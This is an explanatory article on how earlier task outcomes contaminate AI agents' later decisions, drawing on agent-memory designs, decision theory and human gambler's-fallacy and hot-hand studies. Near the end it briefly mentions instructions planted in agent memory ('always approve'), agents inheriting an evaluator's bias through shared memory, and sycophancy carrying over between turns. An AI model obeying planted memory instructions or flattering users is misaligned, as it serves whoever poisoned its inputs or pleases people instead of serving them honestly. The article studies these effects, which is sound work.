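# How outcomes of earlier, unrelated tasks shift the later decisions of AI agents

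## Agents, episodes and the ways the past reaches a new task

Many AI agents work through one task after another and keep some record of earlier tasks, which can affect how they handle the next. Suppose a company uses a single agent for its office work. The agent has to match a supplier's invoice to a purchase order, but it enters the amount in the wrong currency. The accounting system rejects the payment, and the employee in charge writes that the job has failed. An hour later, a programmer asks the same agent to approve or send back a change to the code that resizes pictures on the company's website. The rejected payment seems to have no bearing on whether this code works, though defining exactly when an earlier outcome is irrelevant takes some care. After the failed invoice task, the agent may be less willing to approve the change than it would otherwise have been, more willing, or just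 as willing.

An *episode* is one task from its instruction to its result, and the *outcome* is that result as the agent sees it: a success, a failure, a reward, a loss or someone's verdict. A *session* is one or more episodes during which the agent keeps its conversation. *Carryover* is any effect of an earlier episode on a later decision, good or bad. If the failed invoice affects the code review even though it is no evidence about the code, the carryover is *contamination*.

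### What the model receives

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that could come next. An agent puts such a model in a loop with tools. The model receives the task and a list of possible actions and writes one of them, such as opening a file or clicking a button. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next action. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) writes one turn of this loop as L(q, M, o) → a, where the model L takes the instruction q, a memory M and the current observation o, and produces an action a. The loop ends when the model stops it or reaches a step limit.

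The model can only take into account what fits in its context window, the largest amount of text it accepts at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a window of 200,000 or one million tokens. The window holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the tools, any memory the agent has loaded, the conversation so far and the results of the agent's actions.

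Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The failed invoice can therefore influence the model's review of the code only if some trace of it is in the input during the review. Without any trace, the model computes the same probabilities as one that never handled an invoice. The trace can be an altered setting or a half-finished file rather than anything that looks like a memory, and it can enter the input later as the result of one of the model's own actions.

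Text in a model's input can change its behavior while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. Given six restaurant reviews, each with a one-word label, and a seventh without one, a model will usually supply a label in the same style. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this ability widely known in 2020, and agent memory depends on it. It can also let irrelevant outcomes affect later decisions. A session with five finished tasks and their results looks much like a set of worked examples, so the model has to infer from the content which parts are relevant to the present decision, and it can infer wrongly.

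### Six routes into the next task

The simplest way for the past to reach a new task is through the raw conversation. If the programmer's request arrives in the same session, the context window still contains the invoice, the rejection and the employee's complaint, word for word. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, recommends long-lived threads for important work, where preferences and old decisions can build up. Developers can also trim the history. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears old tool results before the prompt reaches the model. In the invoice case, it could remove the accounting system's rejection but keep the employee's complaint.

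A long session eventually outgrows the window, and then most agents use compaction, which replaces older conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the model writes the summary, and developers can choose to keep the latest turns verbatim. Whether the summary restates the outcome or omits it depends largely on the instructions for writing it. In an older default prompt, since deprecated, Anthropic told the model to lean toward including whatever would prevent "duplicate work or repeated mistakes", which favors keeping failures. OpenAI returns its compaction result as an encrypted item, so a developer cannot read it directly to check whether the invoice is still there.

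A memory file carries text from one session to another. The agent writes a note in the file, and a later session loads it, often before anyone has stated the new task. The note includes the outcome of the earlier task only if the agent considers it worth recording, and the agent may record its judgment of the outcome without the circumstances.

Once the store grows too large to load whole, the agent needs a way to choose from it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe the usual method. The memory is a list of n past tasks and what the agent did in each:

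D = {(q₁, e₁), (q₂, e₂), …, (qₙ, eₙ)}

Here qᵢ is the text of a task and eᵢ the record of the run. When a new task q arrives, an encoder f turns each task text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The agent then computes

sim(q, qᵢ) = f(q) · f(qᵢ) / (‖f(q)‖ ‖f(qᵢ)‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and copies the K records with the highest scores into its input as examples. K is small: the three agents that Xiong and colleagues study retrieve one, three and four records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, add the outcome yᵢ to each record as a third item, so that a failure comes back attached to the run that led to it.

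This score measures how similar two task descriptions are, which is at best a proxy for whether one episode is evidence about the other. "Approve this invoice" and "approve this code change" share a verb and a sentence structure, but the outcome of one may be poor evidence about the other. A rule that always retrieves the K nearest records will do so even when none is similar, so a memory that holds only the invoice episode will return it for the code review.

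Some agents keep a lesson, which is advice the agent writes after an episode, instead of the record or alongside it. The outcome becomes a rule, and the rule's wording determines which later tasks it applies to. After a rejected payment, an agent might write "Check the currency before submitting a payment", which does not apply to the picture code. If it writes "Verify every detail before approving anything" instead, the rule does apply, and nobody reading it in memory can tell that it came from one rejected payment.

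The last route is a saved script or skill that an agent can run again in later tasks. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study of agents that solve up to 40 tasks in one session, describes an agent that wrote a script to fetch contacts ten at a time and stop at 130 records. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and the agent reused it in later tasks, along with its hidden limit. Such a script doesn't record how the earlier episode ended. In other designs, what gets saved depends on the outcome. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, stores a skill only after verifying it.

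### How four research designs write and read memory

Reflexion developed the written lesson in 2023. Later designs used memories in episodes further removed from the ones that produced them.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among three roles. An Actor attempts the task, and an Evaluator scores the attempt, sometimes only as pass or fail. A Self-Reflection model takes the attempt and its score and generates text about what went wrong and what to do instead, which is included in the Actor's input on the next try. The memory usually holds one to three of these reflections. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. In a question-answering test, written reflections raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over showing the agent only its latest attempt. Each new episode is another try at the same task,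 so the earlier failure is clearly relevant to the later decision.

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) moved from learning within one task to learning across many. The agent first practices on training tasks, with Reflexion-style retries, and pools its successes and failures. A model then compares a failed run with a successful run of the same task, or reviews a batch of successes from different tasks, and edits a shared list of rules. It can add a rule, rewrite one, or vote one up or down. A new rule starts with a count of two and is removed if its count falls to zero. Zhao and colleagues included the voting because even successful runs can mislead. The prompt also instructs the model, "Do not mention the trials in the rules", so that each rule will apply generally. The rules therefore contain advice without the outcomes that led to it. On a new task, the agent receives the full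 list of rules, unfiltered by similarity to the task, plus a few successful runs from the most similar training tasks.

Agent Workflow Memory stores routines only from successful runs. In its online version, an evaluator model labels each finished run, and runs labeled "failure" add nothing to memory. From each successful run, the model extracts routines that many tasks might share, such as searching for a product, and replaces specific details with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". The routines are added to the agent's memory before the next task. Wang and colleagues ran the method separately for each website, so routines were reused on the same site, where they could apply. If the office agent used this memory and started a fresh conversation, nothing from the failed invoice would carry over to the code review.

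*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) returned to learning from failures as well as successes. After each task, the same model that did the work judges whether it succeeded, with no correct answer to check against, so a lesson about a "failure" may come from a run that was in fact fine. The model then writes up to three memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of content. It draws strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and words them to apply beyond the particular website or request. For a new task, the agent finds the past task with the highest cosine similarity (K is 1 by default) and puts that task's items into the system prompt. The agent is also instructed to discuss, at each step, whether to use each item, so the method relies on the model to judge relevance correctly. The system adds new items to the pool and never prunes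 it.

In all four designs, a language model decides every step. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) includes *Reflexion*, *ExpeL* and *Agent Workflow Memory* in a comparison and notes that the stored reflection, insight or routine is one more input to the model. A stored lesson works through in-context learning, as the raw conversation does, and the model may follow it too closely or ignore it.

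### What agents in use keep

Commercial agents borrow from these designs but record different things. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, and that knowledge carries over in two kinds of file, instructions that users write and notes that the agent writes for itself. By November 2026, Anthropic described four types of agent notes: facts about the user, feedback (corrections, and approaches the user has confirmed), ongoing project work, and pointers to outside information. Each new conversation loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and the agent opens the longer notes as needed. In June the list of things to save had included debugging insights, but the later list excludes debugging fixes and anything else the agent can work out from the code.

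The feedback notes are the most likely way for an earlier verdict to reach a new task. Claude Code keeps a separate memory folder for each project, so a note about invoices in the finance folder would not normally appear in a review of the website's code. It also deletes transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so a correction can outlast the record of the episode that prompted it.

Codex works more in the background. According to *Codex CLI Memories* (2026), an independent account of the software, a small model summarizes a thread once it has been idle for six hours, and another process merges the summaries into a memory file and a shorter digest once enough have accumulated. Later sessions receive the digest in their system prompt. OpenAI's *Memories* says Codex may retain stable preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and "known pitfalls", which could easily include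 past failures. The feature was off by default in May 2026. Personal agents such as OpenClaw can keep more. In Froger and colleagues' sessions with OpenClaw, the conversation, the memory, the files and the state of the user's applications all persisted from task to task.

### Why designers want carryover

Ouyang and colleagues point out that an agent that starts every task from nothing repeats past errors and discards what it worked out on related problems. Memory can help agents complete more tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. Memory can also reduce the work a task takes. In *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an agent called GenericAgent repeated the same task, and its token use fell by roughly 68% as it distilled its experience into more efficient procedures.

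Jiang and colleagues call the alternative "episodic amnesia". In a self-evolving agent, as they define it, the outcomes of earlier tasks should "actively reconfigure the execution path of subsequent, structurally unrelated interactions". Taken literally, this definition requires the same influence that looks suspect in the code review. It is still reasonable to want this influence, because tasks with quite different structures can share a useful fact. If the invoice had failed because the company's server rejects files over a certain size, the agent would benefit from recalling that limit when reviewing code that uploads pictures. Remembering the wrong currency would not help with that review, but the agent's memory can store both kinds of failure under the same heading.

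## What makes an earlier outcome irrelevant

A wrong currency and a limit on file size can both end in a rejected payment, but only the size limit affects how likely the picture code is to work. Irrelevance is therefore a matter of probability. Let O be the earlier outcome and I everything else the agent knows when it makes the new decision. A state is any fact on which the result of the choice depends, such as whether the code works. O is irrelevant to the decision if, for every such state,

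P(state | O, I) = P(state | I)

An earlier outcome O is irrelevant to a decision if adding O to what the agent knows leaves every probability that matters to the decision unchanged. Contamination is any effect O has on the decision when this condition holds.

The equation depends on I as much as on O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates this with a barometer. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows that the air pressure has dropped. The pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm, in the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's term. Likewise, an agent that knows only that a payment failed has some reason to suspect the company's server, which the code may also depend on, but an agent that has read the error message about the currency has almost none. If a compaction summary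 keeps the failure but drops the reason for it, an outcome that was irrelevant becomes weak evidence.

### One failure, two right answers

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave language models choices between two tools. In a choice of this kind, tool A might have succeeded in 261 of its last 300 runs, while tool B succeeds 65% of the time. They cost the same. A has just failed, and the agent must pick a tool for the next run.

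Suppose first that the runs are independent. An agent that began with no view of A's reliability (a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely) estimates the chance of success after s successes in n runs as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

A's estimated success rate is 262/302, or about 0.868, before the failure and 262/303, or about 0.865, after it. Switching to B because of this drop of 0.3 percentage points would lower the expected success rate by more than 21 points. A would have to fail 102 times in a row before B looked better, and long before then the agent should have stopped believing that the runs were independent.

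Now suppose that an overnight update has left a 5% chance of a lasting fault that makes A fail every time. Without the fault, A succeeds 87% of the time. Its expected success before the run is 0.95 × 0.87, or about 0.83, so the agent is right to try it. Then it fails, and Bayes' rule gives

P(fault | failure) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.13) ≈ 0.29

A's expected success falls to 0.71 × 0.87, or about 0.62. That is below 0.65, so the agent should switch to B.

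Both versions have the same record and the same failure. The right answer changes because a fault can persist in only one of them. The margin is small, since with a 4% prior chance of a fault, A would still be the better choice at 0.66. Judging whether the switch was an error therefore requires knowing what the agent had reason to believe about lasting faults.

Even when runs are independent, A's failure is slight evidence about A's success rate. It would be irrelevant only if the agent already knew that rate exactly. An agent that abandons A because of this failure is overreacting to weak evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calculates how much an AI system's latest result should change people's beliefs about it, and uses that as the benchmark for whether they overreact or underreact. Contamination is the limiting case, in which the earlier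 outcome should not change the belief at all.

### Why the choice should stay the same

The definition concerns probabilities, and it takes an argument to get from there to what an agent should do. The argument has four premises:

1. The earlier outcome changes none of the probabilities that matter.
2. It changes neither the available actions, nor what they lead to in each state, nor how good those results are.
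3. The ranking of actions depends only on the results they can still bring about and the probabilities of those results.
4. An agent with the same ranking chooses in the same way.

It follows that the choice should not vary with the outcome. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the formula makes this plain:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | O, I) · u(a, s)

The sum runs over the states s, and u(a, s) is the value of taking action a in state s. The outcome O appears only in the probability, so it drops out of the sum when it is irrelevant.

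An earlier outcome can change an agent's budget or goals, which complicates the claim that nothing else has changed. The failed payment may have cost the company a late fee or used up half the agent's token allowance, and an agent with less to spend may reasonably review the code more briefly. The employee may also have told the agent to ask before approving anything. The argument still holds if it counts the current balance and instructions among the things that must be the same. Two agents with the same budget left and the same instructions should treat the code alike, even if one lost money that the other never had. A complaint without a new instruction is harder to classify, because it is evidence of what the employee wants but much weaker evidence of what the programmer wants.

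Decision theorists have argued most over whether only outcomes that are still possible should count. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* adopts a version of this premise, in which the ranking of two strategies depends on the probabilities of their consequences "and nothing more". The economist Mark Machina challenged the idea in 1989. Many people prefer £8 for certain to an 80% chance of £14, yet prefer a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8, which is the same choice with both chances divided by four. Suppose such a person can choose between the £8 and the gamble only after winning a draw with a 25% chance of success. If only outcomes that are still possible count, someone who wins the draw should take the £8. On Machina's account, that person also counts the risk already run, so they compare a 20% chance of £14 with a 25% chance of £8 and take the gamble.

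Defenders of the premise reply that people with such preferences may act against their own plans, and would even pay to commit themselves in advance. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if people value risky prospects for their own sake, nobody has shown that acting against the plan is irrational. It also argues that if they value only final results, acting against the plan is irrational, but they can avoid it without changing their preferences.

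Fairness raises a similar problem. Suppose two teams want the only free hour on a server and the agent tosses a coin. The winner should get the hour, even though the toss is no evidence about who needs it more. In *Fairness, ambiguity and dynamic consistency*, Bradley and Stefansson (2025) examine the idea that preferences for fairness make sense because people care about the chances themselves.

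Neither objection gives much reason to treat the failed invoice as relevant to the code review. Machina's survivor treats an earlier risk and the present choice as parts of one gamble, and the coin was tossed to decide who got the server. The invoice was neither a stage in the code review nor a way of deciding its outcome.

People may not behave as Machina's account predicts. In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) had people with different histories choose between £8 and an 80% chance of £14, for real money. Of the 48 people who faced the choice directly, 56% gambled. So did 48% of the 50 people who had first survived one draw with a 25% chance of survival, and 52% of the 46 who had survived six draws with the same overall chance. The differences were not statistically significant, and only 4 of the 144 people mentioned the past when explaining their choice. However,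 with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points. It also did not compare winners with losers, because everyone with a history had won.

An agent can rank its actions the same way and still choose differently. If it finds two actions equally good, it can break the tie in any way without doing worse. Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so they may approve the code on one run and send it back on the next. For these models, the conclusion applies to the probability of each choice, and a single changed answer doesn't prove that the earlier outcome had an effect.

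### Hidden common causes

The hardest thing to establish in practice is that the outcome changes no probabilities, because two events can be linked even though neither affects the other. In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a theater troupe often eat at the same restaurant, where the food is bad on 10% of nights. Each independently falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the leading lady is ill, the probability that the leading man is ill rises from 0.17 to about 0.43. Once the troupe knows that the food was fine, the probability that he is ill is 0.1 whether or not she is.

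A server outage can make an earlier failure relevant to a later one. If the payment system and the code's tests run on the same server, a failed payment is a reason to suspect the server when a test later fails, and to blame the code less. But if the payment's error message was about currency, an outage is a poor explanation for it, and the failed payment gives little reason to suspect the server.

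Two outcomes can also be linked because the same strict grader judges both tasks. If a manager judges the invoice harshly, the same manager is more likely to judge the code review harshly, but the first verdict has no bearing on whether the code works. If the grader changes, the link disappears, though memory may preserve the first grader's influence. *Memory Contagion* (2026) describes an agent that learns to write long answers because its evaluator prefers them. A later agent that uses the same memory also learns to write long answers, even though its own evaluator has no such bias. The effect appeared when only 20% of the stored memories were biased, but not in every system.

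The agent's own skill is the most awkward common cause, because it affects every task. Misreading a currency is some evidence of careless reading, and a careless reader may miss a bug. Philosophers call evidence about one's own reliability higher-order evidence, and they disagree about how it should affect one's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a standard case in which a pilot, Aisha, correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then realizes that thin air at her altitude can impair pilots' reasoning without their noticing, and that pilots there get such calculations right only half the time. Some philosophers hold that she must become less confident that she has enough fuel, since flying on would be reckless. Others reply that her gauges and maps still support her conclusion, and that the altitude has nothing to do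 with how much fuel is in the tank.

Even if self-doubt should count, it justifies less than it may seem to. How much one failure should lower an agent's estimate of its own skill depends on its record. With a uniform prior, one failure lowers the estimated success rate from 0.5 to 0.33 if the agent has no record, but by only 0.003 if it has succeeded at 261 of 300 comparable tasks. An agent that doubts its reading of the code also has reason to distrust its first impression, whether it was that the code is good or that it is bad, so the sensible response is usually to run another test. Sending code back more often needs a further reason, such as that approving bad code is a worse mistake than rejecting good code.

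### The case for letting outcomes spill over

Agents often aren't told whether their tasks are linked. In Nakayashiki's experiment, only some of the records included a statement that failures were independent. Nakayashiki counts switching away from the better tool as a clear error only when the record included it. Without that statement, an agent could reasonably take a recent failure as a sign of a current fault.

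A learner that expects conditions to change should also give recent outcomes more weight. *Anhedonia and anxiety underlying depressive symptomatology have distinct effects on reward-based decision-making* fits the Dynamic Belief Model to people's choices. In this model, the learner assumes on each trial that the reward rate stays the same with probability γ and is otherwise redrawn at random. If γ is 1, the learner never expects a change and gives old and recent results equal weight. If γ is 0.95, it expects a new draw about once every 20 trials, so old results soon have little influence.

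Research on mood offers the best argument for spillover between different activities. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes an animal that learns which trees bear fruit by comparing each reward with the one it expected. If rain makes all the trees more fruitful at once, updating its expectations one tree at a time is slow. After several pleasant surprises, the animal's mood improves and the next fruit seems better than it is. Its expectations for the neighboring trees therefore rise faster, without the animal having to work out what caused the change.

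Mood can also help when rewards follow a trend, as in spring. In one of their models, the average reward v and its momentum m change from one step to the next:

v(t) = v(t − 1) + m(t) + noise

m(t) = m(t − 1) + noise

Mood serves as an estimate of m. While rewards are rising, a good mood lets expectations catch up sooner.

An office agent may be in a similar position. Its tasks share a network, a set of passwords and an underlying model, so a string of surprising failures in different jobs suggests a general problem, even if each failure alone means little. There is also a statistical reason to pool results from unrelated problems. In 1955 Charles Stein discovered that someone estimating three or more quantities can lower the total expected squared error by combining the data, even when the quantities are unrelated. But the estimate of any particular quantity may get worse, which matters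 to an agent that has to judge one code change correctly.

These arguments support small adjustments. Suppose A has failed, as in the version with a possible lasting fault, and the next job calls for a different tool, C, with the same 5% risk of a fault and the same 87% success rate when there is no fault. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a single fault would disable both tools. C's expected success rate is now 62% if the tools are linked in this way and still 83% if they aren't, for a weighted average of about 81%. The failure should therefore lower the agent's estimate by only two percentage points. To prefer an alternative that works 65% of the time, the agent would have to think the link was about 85% likely.

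Mood can also respond to pure chance. In an experiment that Eldar and colleagues describe, people played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. Among participants who had described themselves as emotionally unstable, those who won on the wheel later preferred the second set of machines, and those who lost preferred the first. The wheel gave no evidence about the machines, so its effect on these preferences is contamination in people. Such errors can also compound, because a bad mood makes ordinary results look disappointing, which worsens the mood. *Misperceiving Momentum*, a study of bipolar disorder, describes this as a promising explanation of extreme mood swings.

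Later work has also questioned whether mood tracks reward at all. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* used a task that separated the size of a reward from the information useful for learning, and found that happiness depended on the information. Mood could still play a role in learning, but a narrower one than as a general average of good and bad surprises.

An agent's response to an earlier outcome isn't always justified just because it follows from the agent's assumptions. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) models people who commit the gambler's fallacy (expecting a streak of independent outcomes to reverse) as Bayesians whose prior rules out independence. They update correctly and still reach false conclusions. In the paper's hiring example, some managers explain a streak by concluding that different vacancies attract applicants from better and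 worse labor pools, when there is only one pool. An agent that treats a rejected invoice as a bad sign for all its work may also be inventing a hidden cause, so the test of relevance should be whether the agent's information supports a link between the tasks.

A limit on computation may explain why sensible people rely on an earlier outcome, but it doesn't make that outcome relevant. In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict which of two rods lightning would strike. Participants leaned toward the rod it had just struck, although the strikes were independent. The researchers argue that keeping precise beliefs takes mental resources, so people let older observations fade.

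### Faults that resemble contamination

Earlier text can also distort a later decision through several other faults, which need different remedies. One is stale knowledge, where the agent relies on information that was relevant to the decision but is no longer true. That agent needs to replace a belief, whereas an agent whose code review is affected by an earlier failed invoice needs to disregard that outcome. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) uses the term "contamination" for a case of stale knowledge too, in which models keep acting on an old interpretation after the user has clarified the request. Summarizing the history made this problem worse than keeping the raw history did, possibly because the summaries dropped the signs that an idea had been tentative.

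A long input can make a model overlook a relevant detail. In that case the harm comes from the length of the invoice episode, and an equally long description of a successful payment would do as much harm. Anchoring does not depend on the outcome either. If the invoice was for 4,800 euros and the agent then overestimates the hours a job will take, the number may have raised the estimate whether or not the payment went through.

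Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user. An agent that approves weak code because the programmer seems proud of it is responding to the present conversation. But *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) compared models' internal states across the turns of a conversation and found signs that behaviors such as sycophancy and refusal carry over, most clearly refusal. This carryover is in the model's own way of responding, which need not depend on how an earlier task turned out.

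Planted instructions come from someone who wants to steer the agent, for example by adding "always approve" to its memory. An agent that resists them may still be vulnerable to contamination. Two of the models Nakayashiki tested almost never obeyed a planted order to use the worse tool, but they sometimes chose it because of lessons they had written themselves after a chance failure.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring failures that matter. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) looked at points where a benchmark learner would have considered a wider range of hypotheses in response to failures. At more than half of these points, the language models' predictions had shifted toward the wider hypothesis, but ten of the thirteen models never chose to widen the range when asked to decide. An agent that never changes course after a failure would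 pass any test for contamination, but it would also keep using tool A after the tool had broken.

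## The hot hand, the gambler's fallacy and unrelated outcomes in people

People also misjudge when a past outcome matters, and psychologists have described two opposite forms of this mistake. After a fair coin lands on heads three times in a row, someone who commits the *gambler's fallacy* thinks tails is due and puts the chance of another head below 1/2, while someone who commits the *hot-hand fallacy* expects the streak to continue and puts the chance above 1/2. Both treat independent outcomes as if they were linked.

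The same person can expect a chance sequence to reverse (the gambler's fallacy) and their own success to continue (the hot hand). *Belief revision in quantum decision theory* (Franco, 2008) reviews an experiment by Ayton and Fischer in which people predicted the colors on a simulated roulette wheel. After three results of one color, about 46% predicted that color again, and after five results only 40% did. Yet people who had guessed right several times in a row became more confident in their next guess. Ayton and Fischer proposed that people expect streaks from human performance and alternation from chance devices. In a similar study by Burns and Corpus, people put the chance that a streak would continue at 0.55 when it came from a competition and at 0.45 when it came from an obviously random process.

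### How one belief can produce both errors

The traditional explanation for both fallacies is that people expect a short sequence to look like the process that generates it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected to explaining opposite errors with one principle. In 2002 the economist Matthew Rabin put this explanation in mathematical form, which lets researchers work out when each error should appear.

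Rabin's model concerns people who believe in the "law of small numbers", meaning that they expect even a few outcomes to have nearly the same proportions as a large population. Such a person imagines drawing balls from an urn without putting them back, although the real outcomes are independent. If the urn holds N balls and a share α of them are successes, the believer puts the chance of another success at

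(αN − 1) / (N − 1) after one success

(αN − 2) / (N − 2) after two successes

With N = 8 and α = 1/2, the believed chance drops from 0.5 to 0.43 and then to 0.33. This is the gambler's fallacy, and it is stronger for a smaller urn. For professional decisions, *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) uses a version in which the urn is refilled after every three draws.

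The hot-hand fallacy can arise when the person doesn't know the success rate and has to infer it. Suppose a basketball player is equally likely to be average, making half of all shots, or good, making three quarters, and then makes three in a row. The true chance of such a streak is 1/8 for an average player and 27/64 for a good one, so the probability that this player is good should rise to 0.77. Someone who imagines an urn of eight balls calculates

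average player: 4/8 × 3/7 × 2/6 = 1/14

good player: 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 5/14

and concludes that the player is good with probability 0.83. The streak seems too unlikely for an average player, so the believer gives the player too much credit. Once the urn is full again, the believer expects the next shot to go in 71% of the time, when 69% would be correct.

The difference is small in this example, but people who reason this way will keep seeing changes in ability that aren't there. He finds a similar pattern in the model of hiring managers. After a weak candidate, they dismiss a strong one as the reversal they expected, but they treat a second weak one as powerful evidence that the whole pool is poor.

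### The basketball study and its correction

The best-known evidence for the hot-hand fallacy came from Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky in 1985. According to Franco, basketball fans told them that a player who makes 50% of shots would make 61% after a hit and 42% after a miss. They then had 26 Cornell University players take up to 100 shots each, from a distance at which the player would make about half. On average, the players made 49% of shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses in a row. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers called belief in the hot hand "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

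Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a flaw in this comparison. In a finite sequence of shots, the share of hits among the shots that follow a streak of hits is on average lower than the player's true hit rate, even when every shot is independent. Three flips of a fair coin are enough to produce this bias. For each of the eight possible sequences, the table shows the share of heads among the flips that come directly after a head.

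| Sequence | Flips after a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Two sequences have no flip after a head. The average share over the other six, which are equally likely, is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12

Across all six sequences, 4 of the 8 flips after a head are heads, so the coin has no tendency to reverse. The average is lower because it gives HHH the same weight as HTT, although HHH has twice as many flips after a head. Sequences with more heads tend to contain more of these flips, so each flip counts for less in the average.

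The bias is large enough to change the conclusion of the 1985 study. For a player who takes 100 independent shots and makes half of them, the expected difference between the shooting percentages after three hits and after three misses is −8 percentage points instead of zero. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA in the 2015–16 season was 12 points above the median. In a later replication with only 40 shots per player, the raw difference was −2 points, but the expected bias was −20, so the corrected difference was about 18.

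Basketball players do seem to have hot spells, so fans are not wrong to believe in them, though they may exaggerate the effect. The fans in the survey expected a gap of 19 percentage points after a single shot, which is larger than the corrected gap after three, but Miller and Sanjurjo consider the corrected figure conservative. They also think players and coaches probably sometimes see a hot hand where there is none. Their correction does not make it reasonable to expect a fair coin's streaks to continue.

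The same bias could help explain why the gambler's fallacy persists despite experience. Someone who watches many short sequences of coin flips, and remembers the share of heads after heads in each but not the number of flips, will get the impression that heads follow heads less than half the time.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen and colleagues looked for the gambler's fallacy in the work of professionals who decide one case after another. They estimated how far each decision depended on the one before:

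Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + controls + error

Y is 1 for a favorable decision and 0 for an unfavorable one, so β₁ is the change in the chance of a favorable decision when the previous one was favorable rather than unfavorable. β₁ should be zero if the order of cases is random and only their merits count, but it was negative in all three professions.

The stakes were highest in US asylum courts, where the data covered 150,357 decisions by 357 judges between 1985 and 2013. Each court assigned cases to its judges at random, and the judges heard them in order of arrival. Across all the decisions, a judge was only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case. The effect grew to 3.3 points when Chen and colleagues excluded judges who nearly always decided the same way and limited the data to similar kinds of cases heard on the same day. They estimate that 1.6%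 of the decisions in this group would have gone the other way without the effect. The effect was also about three times as large when both applicants had the same nationality.

The loan officers worked in India and took part in an experiment run by other researchers. They reviewed six real, previously processed applications in random order, and knew that their decisions would not affect any actual loan. Officers whose pay gave them little reason to be accurate were 8 points less likely to approve an application after approving the one before. Among those with moderate approval rates, the drop was 23 points. Paying officers for accuracy greatly reduced the effect. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so after a good loan, the next one was slightly less likely to be good. But the officers weren't told this, and if they had worked it out, those paid for accuracy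 should have alternated more, not less.

Chen and colleagues studied about 1.5 million calls by baseball umpires, using camera records of where each pitch crossed the plate to identify mistakes. For pitches in the same location, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called one on the previous pitch they judged. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones.

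These results could come from the gambler's fallacy or from contrast, in which a case looks worse because the one before it was good. With the gambler's fallacy, a judge who has just granted a strong claim expects the next one to be weak before opening the file, whereas with contrast the judge finds it weak by comparison only after reading it. There is evidence of contrast in speed dating, where people are more likely to reject someone they meet after a very attractive person. But we can't tell which explanation applies to the judges from their decisions alone, because a record of decisions doesn't show when a judge formed an opinion.

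Chen and colleagues tried to separate contrast effects from the gambler's fallacy by also accounting for the quality of the previous case. Under contrast, a better previous case should hurt the current one even when the previous decision is held fixed. For judges and loan officers, the previous decision mattered but the previous case's quality had no reliable effect, which favors the gambler's fallacy. The test is weak, however, because the researchers could measure quality only roughly, and the decision may have been a better guide to how good the case had seemed. Umpires were also slightly more likely to make the opposite call on the next pitch after an obvious strike, as contrast would predict.

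Other explanations fit less well. Judges were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a denial followed by a grant than after two denials, but a grant followed by a denial made no significant difference. If judges were trying to meet a quota, the order of the last two decisions should not matter. Umpires reversed themselves more after correct calls than after mistakes, which is the opposite of what they should do if they were trying to make up for bad calls.

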